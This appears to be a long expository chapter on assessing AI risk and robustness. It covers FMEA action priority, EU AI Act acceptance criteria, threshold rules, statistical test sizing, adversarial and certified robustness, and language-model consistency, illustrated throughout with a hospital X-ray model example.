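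The car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, has changed its method. In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German carmakers' association (VDA) published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). The user looks up the three scores to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The team must improve its controls or document why the current ones are good enough if the priority is high, but need not do anything if it is low.

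The tables do separate some failures that have the same RPN. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives the example of scores of 10, 5 and 2, which are rated high, and scores of 5, 2 and 10, which are rated low, although both have an RPN of 100. But the tables do not separate the pair above. In the full table, printed in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* by the software company Relyence, scores of 10, 2 and 5 and scores of 2, 10 and 5 are both rated medium. The new method therefore fails on one of the simplest examples of what was wrong with the old one. The old method was also better in practice than its formula, because it already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

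The scanner failure rates high in the new table with either occurrence score, and it still rates high after the hospital starts its monthly count. This reflects the risk to patients more accurately than a number that fell by 60% when nothing had changed for them.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of the three scores to see how much work each method creates. A common rule, acting on any RPN of 100 or more, would have required action on 5,141 of them. Acting on high and medium priorities would have covered 5,275, which is not a statistically significant difference, and acting on high priorities alone would have covered 3,199. The RPN cut-off would have missed 249 of the high-priority combinations. Real failures don't have evenly spread scores, so these proportions won't apply to any particular company. Barsalou also says that a real FMEA should never use an RPN cut-off.

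### What coarse ratings are good for

An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, so somebody has to decide which to look at first. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends risk matrices as a way to set those priorities. He accepts the limitations Cox lists and adds that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. But he finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop.

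Much of Cox's criticism is compatible with this defence. Cox asked what could be salvaged, and his minimum requirement, "weak consistency", is that every risk in a matrix's top category should be larger than every risk in its bottom one. A matrix that meets this requirement can still rank the risks in between incorrectly, but it is often good enough for choosing what to test first. A team that starts with the high ratings will get to the medium ones later, so a mistake in the order only delays some tests by a few weeks.

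The defence doesn't cover deciding that a risk is acceptable, because nobody goes back to a failure that the matrix has wrongly rated "low, no action". Action priority is even less suited to that decision, since it ranks the actions a team should take, not the level of risk. To decide whether it can accept the scanner failure, a hospital has to look at the numbers behind the rating, starting with the 20 misses.

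### Probabilities for conditions nobody has tested

All these methods need an estimate of how often a failure will happen. A pump manufacturer can count how many of its last 10,000 pumps leaked. The hospital had no such count for its model before it installed the new scanner. It knew only that the model had caught 95 in 100 cases on images from other machines. An assessor who used that result to enter "5%" in the occurrence column would have been wrong by a factor of four.

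The count can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a chatbot for a regulated advice service that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds over six weeks, the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. An occurrence score set at launch would have been based on less than half the later rate.

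Europe has no official method for rating AI risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's recent guidelines contain a specific method for calculating it.

A range is more honest than a single estimate. If the developer's engineers think the miss rate on an unfamiliar scanner could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the hospital should expect between 1.25 and 10 serious harms a year. A range that wide is a reason to test before the scanner goes into use, whatever rating its midpoint would give. The developer could learn more by testing on a few hundred images from another hospital that already owns the scanner than by arguing longer about whether occurrence is a 5 or an 8.

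### A composite score built on reported incidents

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, try to solve the problem with data. They sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of things that have gone wrong with AI, into 29 groups of failures. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact on a similar scale. A curve turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

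U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

Here L is likelihood, I is impact and e is about 2.718. The full score adds five other ratings, also between 0 and 1, for the sensitivity of the context (C), the degree of regulation (G), technical exposure (T), the reach of the deployment (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R):

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The scanner problem belongs to the "deployment drift" group, which has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, so U is 0.51. For a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the default ratings are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80. The score is 0.74, which is in the "high" tier that starts at 0.70.

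Most of this score has nothing to do with the scanner. In a hospital, the five default ratings alone contribute 0.56, so a failure with zero likelihood would still count as "moderate". The worst possible failure would score 0.90. Because regulation is one of the ratings, a stricter law also raises a system's score, even if its patients are in no more danger.

The curve is flattest for the most severe combinations, which Muhammad and colleagues want it to amplify. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

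Incident counts are also a weak guide to likelihood. The database holds 13 reports of deployment drift and 66 of toxic or misleading output. Anyone can see and report an offensive chatbot reply, but the hospital's 15 extra misses would look like 15 patients whose disease appeared later. The counts also don't show how many systems ran without trouble.

Muhammad and colleagues deal with uncertainty by recalculating each score many times with slightly different inputs. The scores barely change, with standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015. But they vary likelihood and impact by only 10% either way, while the X-ray model's miss rate rose by 300%. CORTEX may be useful as a checklist of what to consider besides frequency and severity, but it gives scores to more decimal places than its inputs justify.

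### Risk acceptance criteria in the standards

Even a perfect rating would only show that the scanner failure is worse than, say, a slow network. To find out whether each is tolerable, the hospital has to compare it with a risk acceptance criterion.

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clauses of ISO 31000. The organisation defines its criteria in clause 6.3, then analyses and evaluates the risks in clause 6.4. It may then treat a risk, study it further, keep its present controls or do nothing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the risk analysis that the Act requires to this part of the standard, but warns that no ISO/IEC or European standard decides which systems the Act treats as high-risk.

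The criteria therefore come first, as they should. ISO 31000 defines them as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to meet its objectives. However, it also recommends reviewing them and changing them if necessary, so a hospital that saw the 80%, reconsidered its objectives and lowered its limit to 75% could claim to be following the guidance.

prEN 18228, which was still a draft when DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) appeared in September, is stricter about the process. Its contents list, as published by iTeh Standards, includes a policy for establishing the objective criteria that providers must have, a process for setting and updating limits on residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind them. Evaluation and testing come in later clauses.

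It also has separate criteria for each residual risk and for all of them together. With the X-ray model, the new scanner and a radiologist who skims would each leave about two patients undiagnosed a year, but the combination would leave ten. Each failure would be within a limit of three, but the combination would exceed an overall limit of five.

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", but does not name that level. It notes that consulting those affected helps to bring different views into the criteria. Patients' associations, for example, could speak for patients. But the draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, so the provider can listen to the association and then choose its own level. The draft's definitions leave the provider little choice for some fundamental rights.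 It describes an absolute right as one that nobody may limit under any circumstances, so it is hard to see how any rate of violations could be tolerable.

### Who should choose the figure

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the AI Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, which leaves providers to judge the level of risk and take suitable measures. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, study what the Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy could mean, using melanoma detection as an example. A program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, but the same program could be useful with a lower score if it only helped family doctors decide whom to refer. Scientists also don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields, and a figure in a law would soon be out of date. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues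 conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, which supports the Act's open-ended approach.

They also warn that the same freedom allows misguided choices that harm people. The provider pays for more training data and loses sales if it delays a release, while patients suffer most of the harm from a miss. Under those conditions, even an honest provider could find 85% good enough. When each provider sets its own limit, products are also hard to compare. If one company promises 90% sensitivity on every scanner and another promises 93% on average, a hospital can't tell which is safer.

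General legal formulas for acceptable risk are also hard to apply. The proposed AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this is unworkable, especially if read narrowly. A provider can always do more. The hospital could have three radiologists read every scan, but that would make the model unnecessary. Safety regulators elsewhere often require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows a provider to stop when the cost of a further reduction would far exceed its benefit. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's "acceptable" residual risk in this light. That seems more workable, but someone still has to decide how much preventing a missed tumour is worth.

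The diversity of AI systems is a strong argument against setting a single figure for all of them, but a much weaker one against setting a figure for one task. Radiologists could agree on a minimum sensitivity for chest X-ray triage without having to agree on anything about credit scoring, and providers could still compete to exceed it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the European standards bodies will set minimums for individual tasks. They expect no explicit guidance on risks and values from the two technical reports on accuracy now under way, one for computer vision and one for language. Medical societies or hospital buyers may be more likely to set such minimums.

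### Choosing what to measure

A limit is a number on a scale, and the result can depend on which scale is used. Suppose the hospital compares its current model with a more cautious alternative that raises fewer false alarms. Both figures for the alternative are invented, and the comparison uses the developer's promised performance on all 20,000 scans.

| | Present model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
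| Missed patients | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 392 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| F1 score | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 89% |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy scans. The rival scores clearly higher on accuracy and F1, though it misses four times as many patients, and the present model scores higher on balanced accuracy.

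Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no technical fact settles such a choice, because each metric contains a judgement about which errors matter more. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. One remedy is to weight the errors openly. In the table, the present model avoids 60 misses but adds 1,568 false alarms, so choosing it means treating one miss as at least as bad as 26 false alarms. Most doctors would probably accept that rate, but the paper warns that assuming any such rate exists is already a value judgement, since it puts a death and a clinic's efficiency on one scale.

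They identify similar judgements in three other places. If developers merge several metrics into one, the merged figure hides how much each counts, and an outside auditor will struggle to work it out. If they keep the metrics separate, they have to set a limit for each, and how strict each limit is reflects their priorities. The choice of test data also decides whose errors count. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers may fail to balance images from different devices in their tests, with possible consequences for patients, as happened with the X-ray model.

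Setting a limit includes deciding what to compare the model with. "As good as a radiologist" could mean the average radiologist or the best one, and the limit could apply to all patients together or to each group separately. The hospital's model, at 91% across all scanners, would pass an overall limit of 90% but fail if it had to reach 90% on each scanner.

### A rule for the threshold

Paul and Nandy offer a simple way to turn "appropriate" into a number that other people can check. Their rule is:

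threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The limit is either the baseline minus the tolerated drop or the floor, whichever is higher. The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is the largest loss of performance the organisation declares it will accept in use. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard.

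The rule was written for robustness tests of language models, but it also works for sensitivity. The X-ray model's baseline sensitivity is 95%. With a tolerated drop of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is the larger of 90% and 92%, so 92%. The model fails both on the new scanner, at 80%, and across the whole hospital, at about 91%. With a tolerated drop of 5 points, the threshold is 90%, so the model passes across the hospital but still fails on the new scanner.

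The floor matters most when a provider has a reason to claim a low baseline. If the developer had claimed only 85%, the baseline minus 3 points would be 82%, but the floor would keep the threshold at 90%. If the floor is too low, the rule is easy to get around. For example, a tolerated drop of 15 points and a floor of 75% give a threshold of 80%, which the model just meets on the new scanner.

Paul and Nandy's software checks that the measured performance reaches the threshold and that the threshold is no lower than the floor. The second check would catch somebody who typed in a lower threshold by hand. A calculated threshold can't be below the floor, because it is the larger of the floor and another number. The software also saves the baseline, the drop and the floor with their sources, so that an assessor can dispute each one.

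They admit that the drop and the floor currently depend on expert judgement, and they tried their system at only two companies, neither in healthcare. The decision is still partly arbitrary, but the rule expresses that part as two numbers that a hospital can ask about before it buys, which is better than a phrase such as "robust performance" in a sales brochure.

A usable limit also needs to specify where it applies and what happens if the model fails. For the hospital, it could require the model to flag at least 92% of diseased scans on each type of scanner, with no more than one false alarm per ten healthy scans, when tested on patients whose images were not used in training. If the model fails on one scanner, radiologists will read that scanner's images in order of arrival until the developer fixes the problem. The limit should also allow for chance, since a model can do well on 100 scans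 by luck.

### When a model misses its limit

Keeping to a limit may cost a developer money. Suppose the X-ray model's developer has promised hospitals an update for October, and tests in September show that the updated model catches only 89% of diseased scans on one type of scanner, below its minimum of 92%. If the developer keeps to its limit, it has to delay the update and may lose sales.

But the developer set the limit and judges the result, so it could also lower the limit to 88% and release the update on time. Outsiders would probably never know about the change unless the developer had published the original limit before the test.

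## Measuring robustness

A published limit is only useful if the developer can show that its model meets it. The limit for the X-ray model is a sensitivity of at least 92% on each type of scanner. Before release, the developer knew only that the model had caught 95 of 100 diseased scans. This result is above the limit but does not show that the model meets it, because none of the scans came from the new scanner, and 100 are too few to establish a sensitivity of 92% even for the old scanners.

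### Planning the test

ISO/IEC's 2021 overview divides a robustness test into six steps. The tester states the goal and the metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the model has met the goal. If it hasn't, the tester goes back to an earlier step, perhaps to plan new tests or change the metrics. A tester who changes a metric after the model fails should keep the first result on record.

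A robustness goal has to be specific. According to the overview, requiring only that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data is too vague, because the same network could pass or fail completely depending on which inputs the tester picks. The overview's example of a well-defined goal adds only that the inputs come from the same domain and the metrics from a list. That is still too loose for a hospital. A goal that specifies the scanner and a minimum score would be better, such as "sensitivity of at least 92% on images from this scanner".

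Next, the tester chooses the conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3 on statistical methods, describes two ways to do this. In the top-down approach, the developer starts with the model's intended use and breaks it down into conditions such as scanner type, patient age and position. In the bottom-up approach, the developer starts with failures seen in the field. The draft recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when there are no failures to study yet. It also requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible, and then in "meaningful combinations". Five disturbances make ten pairs, so the tester has to decide which ones are meaningful.

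The tester can use paired images or two separate sets. In paired data, each normal image is matched with one that differs only in the condition under test, such as a scan of the same patient on the other machine on the same day. Any change in the model's score then comes from the scanner. With separate sets, the patients may differ too. If the hospital put its new scanner in the emergency department, the model might do worse there because many patients can't stand up for the X-ray, and adjusting the image settings wouldn't help. Pairs would avoid this problem but expose patients to extra radiation, so the developer would probably use separate sets and check that the patients are similar, or alter old images to imitate the new scanner. Altered images are easy to make, but they include only the differences that the developer already knows about.

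The tester also has to run the version of the model that the hospital will use. If the hospital's computers store numbers less precisely than the developer's, the scores can change slightly, and the model may no longer flag a scan whose score is near the cut-off.

The overview sorts test methods into three families:

| Method | What the tester does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Runs the model on a chosen dataset and calculates metrics | How many diseased scans does the model miss on the new scanner? |
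| Formal | Proves a mathematical property for a whole range of inputs | Could any change below a given size remove the flag from this scan? |
| Empirical | Watches the system in trials and relies partly on expert judgement | Do the flags arrive in time during a month's trial? |

No single method measures robustness as a whole, and according to the overview, it is usually necessary to combine statistical and empirical methods. A month's trial by radiologists might reveal that a network is slow, which no dataset would show, but another team could judge the same trial differently.

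### Performance under shift and in the worst group

The simplest statistical measures need only a count of correct answers:

performance under shift = correct answers on the changed data ÷ all cases in the changed data

drop = baseline performance − performance under shift

worst-group performance = the lowest performance in any group

Testers often measure performance by accuracy, but sensitivity is more informative for the X-ray model. Measured by sensitivity, the model's performance under shift is 80%, its drop is 15 points and its worst-group performance is 80%.

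A hospital should look at how well a model performs as well as how far its performance drops, because a model with a smaller drop can still be worse. One model's detection rate might fall from 95% to 85% on a new scanner, and another's from 70% to 68%. With a threshold of 5 points, only the second would count as robust under the draft's rule, but the first catches far more disease on both scanners.

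Worst-group performance avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the groups are defined. If the developer groups patients only by age and sex, the new scanner's misses will be spread across all the groups, and none will stand out. The draft requires testers to check each part of the intended domain against its own threshold and to justify how they divide the data. This helps only if someone thinks to divide the data by scanner.

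### What 100 scans can show

A test result is an estimate from a sample. If the developer had drawn another 100 diseased scans from the same hospitals, the model might have caught 93 or 97. A confidence interval shows how far the true figure could plausibly be from the measured one. The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages near 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

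Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 95 of 100 cases caught, p is 0.95 and the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If many testers repeated this procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

The lower end is below the limit of 92%, so the test did not show that the model met the limit even on the old scanners. The developer needed more cases. If the model had caught 380 of 400 diseased scans, which is also 95%, the interval would have been about 92.4% to 96.7%.

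On the new scanner, where the model caught 80 of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. Even the upper end is below 92%, so this is a clear failure, not just bad luck. The interval for the drop between the two sets of scans is roughly 6 to 24 points.

The overview includes "an appropriate statistical test" in the decision on whether a model is robust, but the Part 3 draft's rule for comparing a drop with the threshold doesn't mention a margin of error. Under that rule, the X-ray model would pass with a threshold of 20 points, even though the data are consistent with a drop of 24. A careful tester would compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval.

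### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a model's sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it catches, is at least 90%. The test needs the fewest scans if the model misses none. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would catch n diseased scans in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 scans and 4.7% for 29. A less sensitive model would be even less likely to do so. So 29 diseased scans without a miss are enough to support a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

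This calculation is one-sided, because only a sensitivity below 90% is a concern. The Wilson interval allows for error in both directions, and for 29 out of 29 its lower end is about 88%. A report should state which method it uses.

The same reasoning gives 36 cases for the X-ray model's limit of 92%, and 59 for a limit of 95%. If the buyer allows one miss, the 90% limit needs 46 cases.

However, good models often fail small tests. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 29 cases. A test that allows up to 12 misses in 200 cases is still strict enough to support a claim of 90% sensitivity, and the same model passes it about 80% of the time.

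The hospital scans 100 diseased patients a year on the new scanner, so it would need about three and a half months to collect 29 cases and two years to collect 200. Pooling scans from several hospitals is much quicker. The cases also have to be independent. Twenty-nine images of the same patient are closer to one case than to 29. Patients whose images appeared in the training data aren't independent cases either, since the model may have learned something about them.

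### Why the old scanners could not reveal the problem

The confidence interval for the pre-release test accounts for chance in which patients were chosen. It assumes that future scans will come from the same source as the test scans. The new scanner broke that assumption, and the old images could not have shown how the model would respond to its scans.

More scans from the old scanners would not have shown how well the system performed on the new one. With 9,500 of 10,000 diseased scans caught, the interval would have narrowed to between 94.6% and 95.4%, but it would still have applied only to the old scanners. Cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly trains on one part of its data and tests on the rest, has the same weakness. If all the data come from old scanners, so do all the test scans. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*,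 the original proposal for the standard on formal methods, warns that a network's performance on some inputs does not necessarily represent its performance on others.

Even a few images from the new scanner would have been useful. If 10 of the 100 diseased test scans had come from it and the model had caught eight, the interval for that scanner would have been about 49% to 94%. That range is too wide to prove a failure, but it would have been a good reason to collect more scans.

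Testers could easily dismiss a poor result in a small group as chance, and sometimes they would be right. Suppose a tester divides 200 diseased scans into 20 groups of ten, and the model's true sensitivity is 95% in every group. The chance that measured sensitivity will be 80% or less in at least one group is still 84%. A tester who looks at many small groups should therefore expect some alarming results, and should repeat the test on new cases from those groups before blaming the model.

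### Searching for the worst change

Because an attacker looks for the most damaging change, an average over random changes is the wrong measure of resistance to attack. Testers instead set a maximum size for the change, usually written ε (epsilon), and count a case as correct only if the model gives the right answer for every allowed change:

accuracy under attack at ε = share of cases where F(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

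Here x is the original image, x′ the altered image, y the correct answer and F(x′) the model's answer. The bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in several ways. One common measure (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. Another (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to one pixel or tiny changes to many.

Testers cannot try every x′. If each pixel in a 224 × 224 image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the number of possible images has more than 23,000 digits. Testers therefore use an algorithm to search for a damaging change. The fast gradient sign method calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent does this in many small steps, keeping the total change within the limit. The Part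 3 draft suggests both methods and measures robustness to attack as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong at a fixed maximum change.

Measured robustness is always at least as high as the true figure, because the search for inputs that fool the model may have missed some. If an attack fools the model on 20 of the 95 scans it originally got right, a better attack might fool it on 40. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position* how this has happened repeatedly. Researchers trained models to resist single-step attacks, others responded with multi-step attacks, and a later defence against those attacks failed too. A score under attack should therefore be reported with the name of the attack, its settings and the date.

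A model's confidence is not a reliable measure of its robustness. The Part 3 draft includes a method that treats low uncertainty in a model's outputs as a sign of robustness. But Cullen and colleagues point out that models can be very confident about adversarial inputs, which is part of what makes those inputs dangerous. A model that is 99% confident that an altered scan shows a healthy patient would look robust by this measure, even if the patient were ill.

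### Proving a property for every input

Formal methods avoid missed attacks by proving a property for all the allowed changes at once. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the series, describes the usual procedure. The tester writes the network as a mathematical model and the requirement as a mathematical statement, then uses software to check whether the model satisfies the statement. The software returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

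The standard covers four properties a tester might check. Stability means the output stays the same when the input changes within a set range. Sensitivity is how much the output varies. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the answer most, so a tester could check that the X-ray model relies on the lungs and not on a label in the corner of the image. If experts disagree about the result, the standard suggests they could settle it by a vote. Reachability applies to systems that act in several steps, and a tester can use it to check that an aircraft's collision avoidance system never steers into a collision.

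Most proofs concern local properties, which apply to one test image and the changes around it. For example, a tester might prove that a model still classifies a photograph of a car as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. Proofs for 100 test scans therefore don't cover a new patient's scan. A global property would hold for every possible input, but it is much harder to state. Engineers can list the sensible speeds and distances for an aircraft system, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up an image of a chest.

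A toy network with two pixels shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. The pixels have values a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.05. One neuron calculates a + b and a second passes on a. The network subtracts the second from the first and flags the scan if the result is above 0.2. The tester works with ranges instead of single values:

1. Pixel a lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and b between 0.35 and 0.45.
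2. The first neuron's value therefore lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and the second's between 0.55 and 0.65.
3. The lowest possible result is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25.

Since 0.25 is above 0.2, the network flags the scan whatever the attacker does within the limit, and the tester didn't have to try any altered images to show this.

If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the first neuron's range becomes 0.8 to 1.2 and the second's 0.5 to 0.7. The lowest result the method allows is then 0.1, so the proof fails. But the network is still safe, because its result is always (a + b) − a, which is just b, and b is never below 0.3. The proof fails because the method combines the lowest a in the first neuron with the highest a in the second, although a can't be both at once. The network is safe for any change smaller than 0.2, but the method can prove this only for changes smaller than about 0.067.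 Larger networks have many layers, and the ranges tend to become looser with each one.

A more exact approach uses a solver. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on verifying AI systems, explains how the tester turns the network into a set of equations and inequalities and adds the opposite of the desired property. For the toy network, the solver would look for allowed values of a and b that make the result 0.2 or less. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves there are none, the property holds, as it would for changes of 0.1.

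Verifying a network with a solver can take a lot of computing time. Many networks use neurons that either pass on a value or output zero, so the solver has two cases to consider for each neuron. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations, and modern networks have far more than thirty. Solvers can rule out many combinations early, but the draft classes the verification of deep networks as NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. Testers have to choose between a rough method that scales better and a precise one that may never finish.

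### Certified radius

A certified radius is the distance from an input within which somebody has proved that the model's answer won't change. The largest possible radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer:

r* = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which F(x′) ≠ F(x)

Any certified radius r has to be smaller than r*. In the toy network, r* is 0.2, measured by the largest change to any pixel, and the range method certifies a radius of almost 0.067.

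For larger networks, researchers often use randomised smoothing. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. Cullen and colleagues give the formula:

r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the most common answer's share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. Raising p₁ to 99% and lowering p₂ to 1% increases the radius to 0.58.

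This method works with almost any model, and a computer can process the noisy copies in parallel. But the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not the original model, so a hospital would have to use the vote in practice too. The estimates also come from a sample, so there is a small, known chance the certificate is wrong. More noise can increase the radius, but it may also hide a faint tumour.

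The certified radius of 0.32 is an ℓ2 distance, which combines the changes to every pixel in the image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker who spreads the change evenly over 224 × 224 pixels can change each by only about 0.0014, roughly a third of one shade in an ordinary 256-shade image. A new scanner might make every pixel 0.1 darker, which is a distance of 22.4, or 70 times the certified radius, so the certificate wouldn't cover that change.

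Certified regions are so small for two reasons. Small changes to an ordinary image often do make a neural network fail, and no correct method could certify a region that includes such a change. The methods also often can't prove all the robustness a network has, as with the toy network. Testers can ask for proofs about other kinds of change, such as rotation or brightness, but they have to describe the change mathematically first. Nobody could have done that for the new scanner without some of its images.

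### What a certificate is worth

In a paper subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a certificate shows only how far an input is from getting a different answer, not whether the current answer is correct. If an attacker has altered a diseased scan so that the model calls it healthy, the altered scan can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes won't correct the mistake. A hospital can't tell from the certificate whether a scan is really healthy or has been altered in this way.

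In the extreme case, a model that labelled every scan healthy would be certified as robust to changes of any size in any scan, because its answer would never change.

Cullen and colleagues add several practical objections. An attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation, or use another method, perhaps tampering with the training data. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so the paper recommends giving access only to trusted people. The certified regions are often so small that changes outside them would still be invisible to a person. The greatest worry is that users will read "guaranteed" as "safe" and drop other precautions, which the paper calls "security theater".

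Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a partial guarantee still improves security, but they think the way people present certificates is likely to do more harm than the guarantee does good. They offer no measurements of how users react, so this concern is plausible but unproven.

The objection that a certified answer may be wrong is much weaker in a pre-release test, where the tester knows the right answers, than for a model in use, where nobody does. The tester can count only the scans that the model gets right and can certify at a chosen ε. Their share of all the scans tested is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and the model's accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound. If the model is correct and certified on 60 of 100 scans, and the best attack leaves it correct on 75, its true accuracy under attack at that ε lies between 60% and 75% for those scans. A narrow guarantee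 is worth having if the buyer also knows the kind of change it covers, the radius and the share of correct answers.

### Benchmark results for image models

Public benchmarks test many models against the same changes, which makes the models easier to compare. Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, so the ones below are useful mainly as history.

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a standard photograph collection with 15 kinds of damage added, including blur, noise and snow, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a widely used image model at the time, correctly classified about 76% of the original photographs and about 39% of the damaged ones. This drop was much larger than the X-ray model's, though the strongest settings damage images more than a working scanner would.

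Progress against attacks has been slower than on ordinary images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The model was right about 94% of the time without an attack. The researchers estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would level off at around 90%, partly because some of the changes made the pictures hard to recognise.

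A hospital could not learn much about its X-ray model from either score. The test photographs show animals and vehicles, and the damage to them differs from the changes a new scanner would introduce. Cullen and colleagues likewise criticise research on certificates for relying heavily on a few standard datasets. A benchmark can help a developer choose between training methods, but a hospital still needs to test its model on scans from its own machines.

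### Rewording and repeated runs

With language models, the tester changes text instead of pixels. The Part 3 draft describes tests in which software swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, so a developer can run thousands of these tests with little effort, but a model that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass.

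Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released that year. This was the most extreme case, and the model is now old, but it shows why a score from a single prompt can mislead. A tester should report the average and the worst result over several reasonable wordings. Ten wordings of 100 questions are still only 100 independent questions, so the tester should not calculate the confidence interval as if there were 1,000.

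Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. If a hospital's booking agent succeeds in 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. This matters less to a programmer who can run a model several times and keep the best answer than to a patient who needs the agent to book the right scan the first time.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2024) used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, to measure how consistently models complete the same task. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model then, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts at fewer than 25% of them. If failures had fallen at random across tasks and attempts, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model completed some tasks almost every time and was erratic on others. Today's models are far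 more capable, but a buyer can still ask for both figures, since a high average may hide tasks that the model fails about half the time.

Formal proofs have so far been of little help with language models. Most large language models are transformers, and the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods identifies self-attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others, as the hardest part to verify. A small change in text is also difficult to define, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a radiology report.

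### What the standards leave to the tester

The 24029 series gives testers a method but leaves them to choose most of the important numbers. The Part 3 draft requires testers to document and justify their choice of data and threshold. It doesn't specify how many cases to use, what level of confidence to reach, how to divide the patients into groups or how large ε should be. The 2021 overview acknowledges that there is no general way to assess whether a dataset is relevant and that this often depends on human judgement. Two competent testers could therefore follow the same document and reach opposite conclusions about the X-ray model if one used scans from the old machines and the other used scans from the new ones.

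Some of this freedom is unavoidable, for the same reason that a single pass mark wouldn't suit every system. But a standard could require results for any system to include the number of cases and a confidence interval. That would have shown the hospital that 95% meant between 89% and 98% on the old scanners. ISO/IEC has closed the vote on the draft of Part 3, which was still under development in June 2026.

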